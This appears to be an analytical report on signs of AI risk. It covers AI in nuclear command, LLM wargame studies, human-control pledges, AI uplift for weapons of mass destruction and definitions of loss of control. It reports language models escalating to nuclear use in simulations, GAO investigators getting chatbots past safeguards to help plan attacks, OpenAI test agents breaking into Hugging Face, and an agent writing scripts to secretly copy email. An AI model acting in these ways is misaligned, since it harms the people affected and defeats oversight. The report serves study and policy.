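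A launch order travels through a communications network to crews who check that it is genuine and carry it out. AI could help by routing messages around damaged links, but it could also replace the crews, who are the last people able to refuse. A cyberattack at this step is dangerous even if it can't forge an order, because a leader who fears losing contact with the weapons has a reason to give commanders advance permission to fire.

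### What one officer contributed in 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks before.

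Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

The computers had rated the alarm as highly reliable. Petrov considered whether an attack of this kind made sense, which the computers did not check. That took some knowledge of how wars start and some distrust of his equipment. Designers could build such a check into a modern system if they thought of it, and a general AI model might even make it unprompted, but nobody could be sure of that before the alarm came.

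Petrov's correct judgement was also partly luck. He said afterwards that he had been far from certain, and another officer might have passed the alarm on as genuine. Even then, Soviet leaders would have had to believe it and order a launch, so the incident doesn't prove that war was minutes away.

### How fewer false alarms could mean more risk

Replacing fallible people with better machines could reduce the risk or raise it, depending on how leaders react to the improvement. Suppose that a warning system has a 1 in 100 chance each year of producing a convincing false alarm, and that leaders would launch on 2 percent of such alarms. AI then cuts false alarms to 1 in 1,000 a year, but leaders come to trust the system so much that they would launch on 30 percent of them. (All these figures are invented.)

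yearly risk of a mistaken launch = chance of a false alarm × chance that leaders launch on it

before: 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000

after: 0.001 × 0.30 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000

The risk is 50 percent higher even though the warning system is ten times better. If leaders' readiness to launch had stayed at 2 percent, the risk would have fallen to 2 in 100,000. AI in early warning could therefore improve safety greatly, and in this example it lowers the risk as long as readiness stays below 20 percent.

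Leaders would have some reason to trust the better system more. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a real attack, and both systems would always detect one. About one alarm in 100 would be real with the old system, and about one in 11 with the new one. An alarm from the new system is therefore about nine times as likely to be real, but ten out of 11 are still false. Leaders could easily overlook this after years of hearing that the system almost never fails.

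Engineers can count false alarms, but nobody can measure how ready leaders are to launch on one, except perhaps by watching them in exercises. The risk of a mistaken launch depends on both, so a government that reports a more accurate warning system has disclosed only part of what is needed to judge that risk.

### What language models do in simulated crises

If officers or leaders consult a language model, the risk depends partly on what it tends to advise. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases arms races ended in nuclear use.

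*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a more elaborate simulation, run at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

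The table shows how often each model reached or passed each level. Tactical weapons are meant for use on a battlefield, and strategic weapons are aimed at an enemy's homeland.

| Model | Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
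| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played a side only 14 times, so 7 percent is a single case, and that case was deliberate. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from simulated accidents, which raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

Some reports have exaggerated the study's findings. AI Frontiers, for example, repeats the claim that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The 95 percent figure is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which can mean no more than putting forces on alert. The models used nuclear weapons in fewer games than that, though still in most.

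Two other results bear more directly on real nuclear command. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of its games without a deadline but in every game with one, and a real alarm always has a deadline. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Eight of the 30 possible actions were concessions, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

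Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the data company Scale AI, got answers that seem much less aggressive. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and gave every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either one. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

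The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Greater consistency did not always mean more restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model in crises and also recommended nuclear use most often. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

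GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so its results can be compared. Repetition explains part of the difference. If a model had a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 0.28), and Payne's games lasted roughly 16 turns on average. GPT-5.2's 64 percent is well above that. The rest of the difference probably comes from the setting, since a model in Payne's games can lose and faces an opponent who escalates in return.

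A wargame can therefore show that a model's restraint in one format doesn't carry over to another. This matters to anyone who might buy a model for a military staff because it gave sensible answers in a test. A wargame can't show how likely a war is. Neither study had people do the same tasks for comparison, and nobody in a simulation has anything to lose. A military would also give its system its own instructions and data, which could change the advice. Most importantly, a wargame can't show whether any government asks a model for advice in a nuclear crisis.

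### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom have a broader policy of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes both. The Chinese-American statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a government could completely automate its warning and assessment without violating it. The French and British policy seems to also cover the information a leader relies on.

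Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having promised in some form to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers, Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Congress could change that in a later act.

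The General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025 with resolution 80/23, which demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications, and urged nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan abstained.

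None of the states that had promised human control voted for the General Assembly resolution demanding that states maintain it. They may still have been sincere, since a state could accept the principle and object to outsiders setting rules for its most secret systems. American diplomats said a separate resolution on military AI in general risked leading to centralised global control over a critical technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the American vote against the nuclear resolution as consistent with that outlook. General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, and the nuclear resolution asks only for voluntary reports on their measures.

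Discussion continued in 2026 but produced no new commitment of comparable weight. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that UN members met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June for an informal exchange on military AI, the first such gathering under UN auspices. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that an Indian delegate told a UN debate on 19 October that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". This repeats the narrow promise about the final decision, but India had abstained on the broad one. Nuclear diplomacy in general was going badly. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) mentions that the conference to review the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons ended in May without consensus.

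### Would a leader hand over the decision?

A guest author in AI Frontiers thinks that promises about launch authority address the wrong problem, because no leader would give AI the most important decision of their life. Elected leaders would face public outrage for proposing to do so. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power, and in China one man holds the authority to launch. Militaries also have little need for AI for nuclear decisions. They want it to find and hit moving targets quickly, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen long in advance. A study of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI projects found none for nuclear decisions.

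On this view, the danger comes from AI's effects on the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons. An AI arms race makes governments feel less secure. Fake images and faulty analysis can mislead them, and the author points out that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images. AI also helps steer hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences and so could cut the time for a decision to under ten minutes.

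The argument against full delegation is persuasive, but the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built in the 1980s, is a partial counterexample. According to accounts that emerged after the Cold War, leaders could activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership failed, a few officers in a bunker could order a full launch. The Soviet leadership had reportedly considered and rejected a version without the officers. So leaders who feared a surprise attack did arrange to hand over the launch decision, but only to other people. They also kept Perimeter secret, even though a secret system can't deter an attack.

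The author is less convincing in saying that leaders would not "blindly follow" a machine's advice against their own judgement, because that judgement depends on what their staff report. If an AI system selects which of 1,000 signals an officer sees, or which three options reach the president, it has influenced the decision before the president has formed an opinion. Jensen and colleagues similarly argue that language models may shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers, even if people make the final decision.

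Time pressure makes it harder to check an assessment. Advisers with half an hour can question it and call another warning centre, but with six minutes they may have to accept it. Hypersonic gliders would reduce warning time more for a state that relies mainly on radar than for one with good satellites. Satellites can usually detect the rocket that launches a glider, so the second state would still know early that something was coming, though it might not know where the glider was heading until much later.

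### How much an outsider could learn

Suppose a president has six minutes, a single assessment produced by an AI system, and one recommended response, and gives the order. Nobody in the room had the time or the information to reach a different conclusion. The government has still arguably kept its promise of human control, because a person made the final decision, and that is the usual test of whether AI has taken over.

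Better indicators are whether officers can see the original sensor data, whether they record their own assessment before seeing the AI's, and whether they could still do the job if the AI failed. Exercises could measure how much they depend on it. If officers caught 90 of 100 planted false alarms before they had an AI assistant and only 40 afterwards, the AI would have gained a great deal of influence without any change in formal authority. Governments would not want to publish poor results, but they could publish the rules for such checks without revealing how their sensors work.

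Outsiders must rely on weaker evidence. An announcement that a machine is allowed to order a launch would justify treating the risk as serious immediately, whatever AI was involved. So would good evidence that a state had dropped its requirement that independent sensors agree, or had adopted launch on warning because it feared that AI could find its submarines. A contract for AI in a warning system is much weaker evidence of increased risk, because better warning can reduce the risk.

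The lack of any such announcement by late 2026 is only mildly reassuring. The study of Chinese requests could find only what the military chose to publish, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years. Delegation would require new equipment and procedures, which a spy or defector might reveal. But a staff officer could start asking a language model to summarise the night's alarms without any new equipment or procedures, and even the officer's own government might not know.

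## How much help with making weapons of mass destruction is too much?

Developers can test whether their own models would help someone make a weapon, so this sign should be easier to read than those involving nuclear command, which outsiders cannot test. But the evidence is mixed. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored most virologists on questions about their own specialities. That summer, novices who could use o3 and its rivals were no more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks than novices who had only the internet.

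### Compared with what?

A claim about uplift means little without a baseline for comparison. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, got four popular chatbots to supply information for planning bombings or attacks on the electricity grid. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that this took less than 12 hours for each chatbot, and that GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable". Anthropic objected that the test didn't show any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and GAO conceded that a controlled comparison would be useful. GAO showed that people can get past the safeguards, but Anthropic, though it has an interest in making this objection, is right that the test didn't measure uplift.

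OpenAI measures uplift against a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so the measured uplift grows as models improve. A comparison with the previous model shows only what one more release adds. If each of four successive releases raised a novice's chance of success by a fifth, each increase would look modest, but together they would double that chance (1.2^4 ≈ 2.07).

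One can also compare the model with a human expert, as Karnofsky does in his tripwire for novices. This standard is hard for a model to meet, and a model that falls well short of it could still help a great deal, because hardly anyone who wants a biological weapon has a virologist to ask.

### Novices, states and experts

How much help is too much also depends on who gets it. A novice may want to make a weapon that others have made before. A state with a weapons programme may want better results, or the same results with fewer specialists. An expert may want to make a new weapon that no country has prepared for.

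The companies' thresholds fit novices and experts better than states. OpenAI's come from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind's CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threshold comes from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 briefly defines the company's two levels, CB-1 and CB-2 (CB stands for chemical and biological).

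| | Novice, known weapon | State programme, better results | Expert, new weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for people with basic technical training in creating a known threat | No separate level | Critical: enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without a person |
| Anthropic | CB-1: meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background in making a known weapon | No separate level | CB-2: functionally replacing the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons |
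| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift 1: help for actors with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | The same level, if the programme is modest enough | No separate level |

None of these definitions contains a number, so even if a perfect experiment showed that a model makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed, people could still argue about whether that is "meaningful". OpenAI's Critical level is clearer where it describes a model that does everything itself, and no such case is known. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials or running unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous pathogen.

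Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to come closer to covering the state programme. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes in company documents, it once concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In a change Anthropic calls a clarification, version 3.3 of its safety policy raised the threshold, so that a model must now be able to stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a new weapon.

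The new wording is harder to meet. A model that saved a team of experts a year of work might have crossed the old line, but it would not cross the new one if the team still needed its experts. In Anthropic's defence, the new wording is easier to test. Evaluators can check whether a model does a particular specialist's job as well as the specialist does, whereas it is hard to judge how much help to a team of experts is too much, because almost any good scientific tool helps them somewhat. But the new wording could miss a model that helps a state get its existing weapons programme to work sooner, which is one of the harms that Karnofsky wanted a tripwire for.

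### Why biology gets most of the attention

Advice helps more with some kinds of weapon than others. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Few states have the industry to produce either, governments guard the stocks closely, and a chatbot can't supply the material. A radiological weapon, which scatters radioactive material, could make part of a city unusable and frighten many people, but it would probably kill few.

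Chemical weapons have killed a great many people in wars. But a poison does not multiply, so an attacker who wants more victims generally needs more of it and has to deliver it to them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed just over a dozen people.

A contagious disease spreads by itself, so a small group could in principle cause harm on the scale of a pandemic. Much of the equipment is also common in medicine and research, so a lack of know-how is a larger part of the obstacle for an attacker, and a language model can offer that know-how.

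Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 has a chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its threat models focus on biology. The company's current levels cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also sets thresholds for those two and leaves nuclear and radiological weapons for further research. Putting chemical and biological weapons first makes sense for novices and terrorists, but less sense for states, because a government that already has the uranium might benefit from constant engineering advice from an AI.

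### From written questions to the laboratory

Four kinds of evidence bear on these thresholds. The closer a test comes to the real task, the slower and more expensive it gets.

*Knowledge tests* give written questions to the model alone. In the best-known result, o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by one of the organisers of the laboratory trial (METR, 2026). Developers can repeat a test like this on every new model.

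In *expert red-teaming*, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model and judge how much its answers would help someone build a weapon. Unlike a written test, this lets them follow up on vague answers. But the result is an opinion about what would happen, and two specialists may disagree.

*Planning trials* compare groups of people. *Human uplift trials* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, describes one run by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined, which included OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

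*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for biology tasks done on a computer. Novices with language models consistently beat novices with only the internet. On several sets of tasks they also beat trained experts, even though the models had their usual safeguards.

*Laboratory trials* are the most direct test, because participants have to do the work by hand. Until 2026, public trials were short or very small, with ten or fewer participants.

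### What 153 novices achieved

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, but with every known AI tool blocked.

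Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. They worked on five harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got no instructions and had to pick their materials from a list that also contained useless ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The main outcome was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759), and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it.

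The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them.

After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model. The estimated uplift on a typical task was 1.42-fold, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So if ten novices in 100 could do such a task with the internet alone, about 14 could do it with both the internet and AI, but the true figure might be anywhere from seven to 26. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5 percent.

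This trial is weaker evidence that language models don't help novices than people have taken it to be. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Experts and superforecasters in a companion study expected 12 and 27 percent. The tasks turned out to be much harder than any of them expected. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The pooled estimate of 1.42 makes better use of the data, but the team chose that analysis after the main one showed little. The safest conclusion is that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory.

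Funding came from Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. Each funder had one representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication, but neither had authority over the design.

### How can a model beat virologists and barely help a novice?

The novices had access to o3 throughout the trial, so a difference between models can't fully explain the gap. One reason for it is that experts write the questions in a knowledge test, using technical language and picking out the relevant facts. A novice looking at a cloudy dish doesn't know which facts are relevant. In the trial, 40 percent of the people with AI never uploaded a picture, which would have been the easiest way to show a model what had gone wrong. Those who used the models more did not do detectably better. Both groups rated YouTube as their most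 helpful resource, presumably because some skills are easier to copy from a video than from a description.

The models explained fairly well how to grow cells, but they also often pointed participants to the wrong DNA sequences and supplies. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* mentions a later analysis of the participants' conversations with the models by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They found frequent bad advice and concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier.

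Small errors matter more in a long project than in a test. An adviser who is right 90 percent of the time would get an excellent mark on a written test. In a 20-step procedure where any mistake ruins the result, the same adviser would get every step right only about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). An expert would catch many of the mistakes, but a novice could not recognise them.

Zhang and colleagues' result fits this account. Using a model, their novices beat experts at tasks done entirely on a computer. Difficulties arise in the laboratory, where someone has to apply the model's answer, carry out many other steps correctly and, when an experiment fails, work out which step went wrong.

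If the novices failed mainly because the models gave them bad advice, better models will help them more, perhaps soon, but a better model will help much less if they failed because they lacked hands-on training. The trial's own data support both explanations, and the analysis of the conversations provides some further evidence for the first.

### The readings in 2026

The judgements Anthropic publishes with each major model became more worrying over the year. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) quotes the company's admission that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's tests, Anthropic judged in April that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the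 CB-1 threshold for known weapons.

In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and decided that it did not reach CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds. The company called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. Although it placed the model below CB-2, it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant uplift to well-resourced actors, which seems to mean the state programme in the middle column of the table.

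In July, Anthropic also judged Claude Opus 5 to be above CB-1 and below CB-2. On 1 September it again placed Mythos 5.1 in that range, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same result. The company found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. These weaknesses limit how well it can replace scarce experts.

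On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. This difference in access suggests that the company still considers the underlying model able to help someone make a known weapon.

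OpenAI had already made the equivalent decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

A CB-1 reading is compatible with the laboratory trial's results because they concern models about a year apart and the companies have set themselves a different burden of proof. Hong and colleagues looked for evidence that models help, while Anthropic and OpenAI act when they can't rule out that models help. Both approaches are reasonable, but a model "treated as CB-1" has not necessarily been proven to let a novice make a weapon.

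The CB-2 findings are harder for an outsider to check. MCNAIR, which published an independent review of the finding on Mythos 5.1, points out that the finding depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May 2026. If specialists conclude that a model makes too many mistakes to replace them, outsiders have to trust the specialists, the company that chose them, and the company's interpretation of their reports.

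Another difficulty is that the tools most likely to help an expert make something new may not be chatbots. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute with Evo, a family of models trained on genomes instead of text. Sixteen of the genomes the models designed became working viruses that infected and killed bacteria. These viruses don't infect people. But a comparatively small specialised model designed them, and a threshold that a company applies only to its own general-purpose models would not cover such a tool.

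### Are materials, skill and intent the real obstacles?

Sceptics think the focus on models overlooks what has prevented such attacks. Information about dangerous pathogens was available long before chatbots. But an attacker also needs materials, equipment, hands-on skill and, above all, the wish to kill indiscriminately with a weapon that may fail or harm its maker, and very few people have all of these.

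History supports doubts that AI will greatly increase the threat of terrorists using weapons of mass destruction. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* reports that, despite years of official alarm, terrorists' efforts with such weapons after 2001 amounted to crude experiments of low lethality. Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons without success before it turned to nerve gas. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, but the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory, who would have had little need for a chatbot's help. Homeland Security Newswire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* adds that terrorists have usually preferred technologies that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Engineered viruses have none of these qualities, unlike explosives, guns and vehicles.

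The laboratory trial also supports the sceptics' view, perhaps more strongly than its results alone would. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and the right materials, and did not have to hide, whereas a real attacker would first have to obtain the laboratory and materials, and do so in secret. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, work full-time and choose helpers with some training.

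The obstacles can also change. Access to materials depends on policy, and the United States has recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Hands-on skill is partly unwritten knowledge, and a model with a camera feed could teach some of it. In the trial, more than half of the novices without AI managed cell culture, which was supposed to be the task that most needed a human teacher. The experts had overestimated how hard that skill was to learn alone, but underestimated how hard the other tasks were.

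Intent is harder to measure, but some people clearly intend to kill and are interested in AI. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), a researcher who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram reports that the group has used leading models since 2023. The former members said it used them for help with captured weapons, bombs and drones. None of this is close to a weapon of mass destruction, and former members may exaggerate. Their account fits the sceptics' view that terrorists like practical tools, but it also suggests that AI has become one of them.

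Anthropic has found more ambiguous cases among trained scientists. In September 2026 it described five in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked them. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), which quotes the New York Times, adds that Anthropic could not tell whether the purpose was legitimate. Trained scientists already have the skill and often the materials, so two of the three obstacles would not stop them. A trial with undergraduates therefore doesn't measure how much a model would help trained scientists.

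Those who are worried also reply that new models come out faster than trials can test them. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before the trial ended. By the time of the Opus 5.5 reading, the trial was 13 months old, and no comparable public trial of newer models is known. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, one of the worst weaknesses of the models they tested.

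A better trial would also have to be bigger. If about 6.6 percent of novices succeed with the internet alone, a standard calculation shows that a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to detect a doubling four times out of five. At 156 hours each, they would need 78,000 hours of supervised laboratory time to produce one result, about models that may be out of date by the time the result appears. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, still argues for repeated laboratory measurement. Easier tasks would make smaller differences detectable, because more people would succeed at them.

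The reply about speed has a limit, though, because better models help only to the extent that bad advice is the obstacle. Repeating the trial with much stronger models would provide some of the more useful evidence on this question. If it again found an uplift of about 1.4, the sceptics would have a good case that the rest of the difficulty has other causes, whereas an uplift of five would make it hard to argue that information doesn't matter.

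Until then, we have to rely on opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts expected the risk to rise substantially if models passed certain tests, though turning a test result into a probability takes several more assumptions.

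### Where would a first attack come from?

In October 2026 the Belfer Center at the Harvard Kennedy School published a pre-mortem of a major terrorist attack carried out with AI. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out how it came about. An attack counts as major here if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, the same cutoffs as in California's SB 53.

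In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says the AI model behind an attack with a weapon of mass destruction will probably be either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, or a closed one that its developer has guarded badly. A developer that controls all access to its model can combine refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of suspicious users, which Casper thinks work very well together, though not perfectly. With an open-weight model, an attacker can remove the refusals for at most a few thousand dollars, or download a copy from which somebody has already removed them.

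Casper sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", and thinks an attack of this kind will happen eventually. He is most confident about hacking, where he regards the best models of 2026 as far better than people. He is less sure about biological and chemical attacks, because researchers publish less on them and no major incident has occurred, though he mentions a case in India in which attackers consulted models about making poisons such as ricin. He thinks nobody knows how much these models could help someone who got the most out of them.

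Forecasters also think a harmful event of about this size is likely over a longer period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent, that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by the end of 2050. Neither that survey nor the Belfer Center's definition requires a weapon of mass destruction. An attack on a hospital network or an ordinary bombing planned with a chatbot could meet the 50-death cutoff, so these forecasts are weak evidence about the risk of engineered disease.

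If Casper is right about the source, the readings above mostly concern models that are unlikely to be used first. They are useful as advance notice, because he estimates that open models stay about six months behind closed ones in general ability. In April 2026, Anthropic thought one of its models had probably crossed CB-1, so an open model might have been equally helpful by about October. The delay could be longer in biology, because a developer can leave hazardous research out of the training data, and that protection is harder to undo than a trained refusal. But developers choose whether to do this, and an attacker needs only one open model whose developer didn't.

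## What would show that people are losing control of AI systems?

People can lose control of AI in two ways. A system may act against their wishes while they cannot correct or stop it, or a dangerous capability may reach people who should not have it after someone steals a model or publishes it for anyone to download. Signs of the first come from how AI systems behave, and signs of the second from how fast a capability spreads.

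### Degrees of lost control

Apollo Research, which studies deception and similar behaviour in AI models, published the *Loss of Control Playbook* in 2025 (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The playbook compares existing definitions of loss of control and finds that they differ on basic points, such as whether people could regain control after losing it. It then places 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

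They derived three degrees of loss of control from this. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The boundary between the first two is roughly the amount of economic damage at which the US government treats an event as national.

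An AI that ruled a country forever without killing anybody would be hard to classify under this scheme, because its persistence would be as high as possible but its severity would fall short of extinction. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it is too uncertain. Persistence is probably the better guide to whether people have lost control, since ordinary accidents can also be severe. A harmless program that nobody can remove is stronger evidence that people have lost control than an expensive mistake that an engineer fixes in an hour.

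Two cases from 2026 show how much the answer depends on the definition of losing control. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) when they broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took eight days to notice. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that, in the autumn, another OpenAI agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

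A US bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, has one of the broadest definitions of loss of control, covering any system that operates "beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". *The Missing Boundary* (2026) sets three conditions: an agent takes an action its operator did not authorise, the action changes something observable outside the agent, and no safeguard interrupts the change. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the UN General Assembly, asks in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) whether people can reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the strictest definition, which requires that a system be outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

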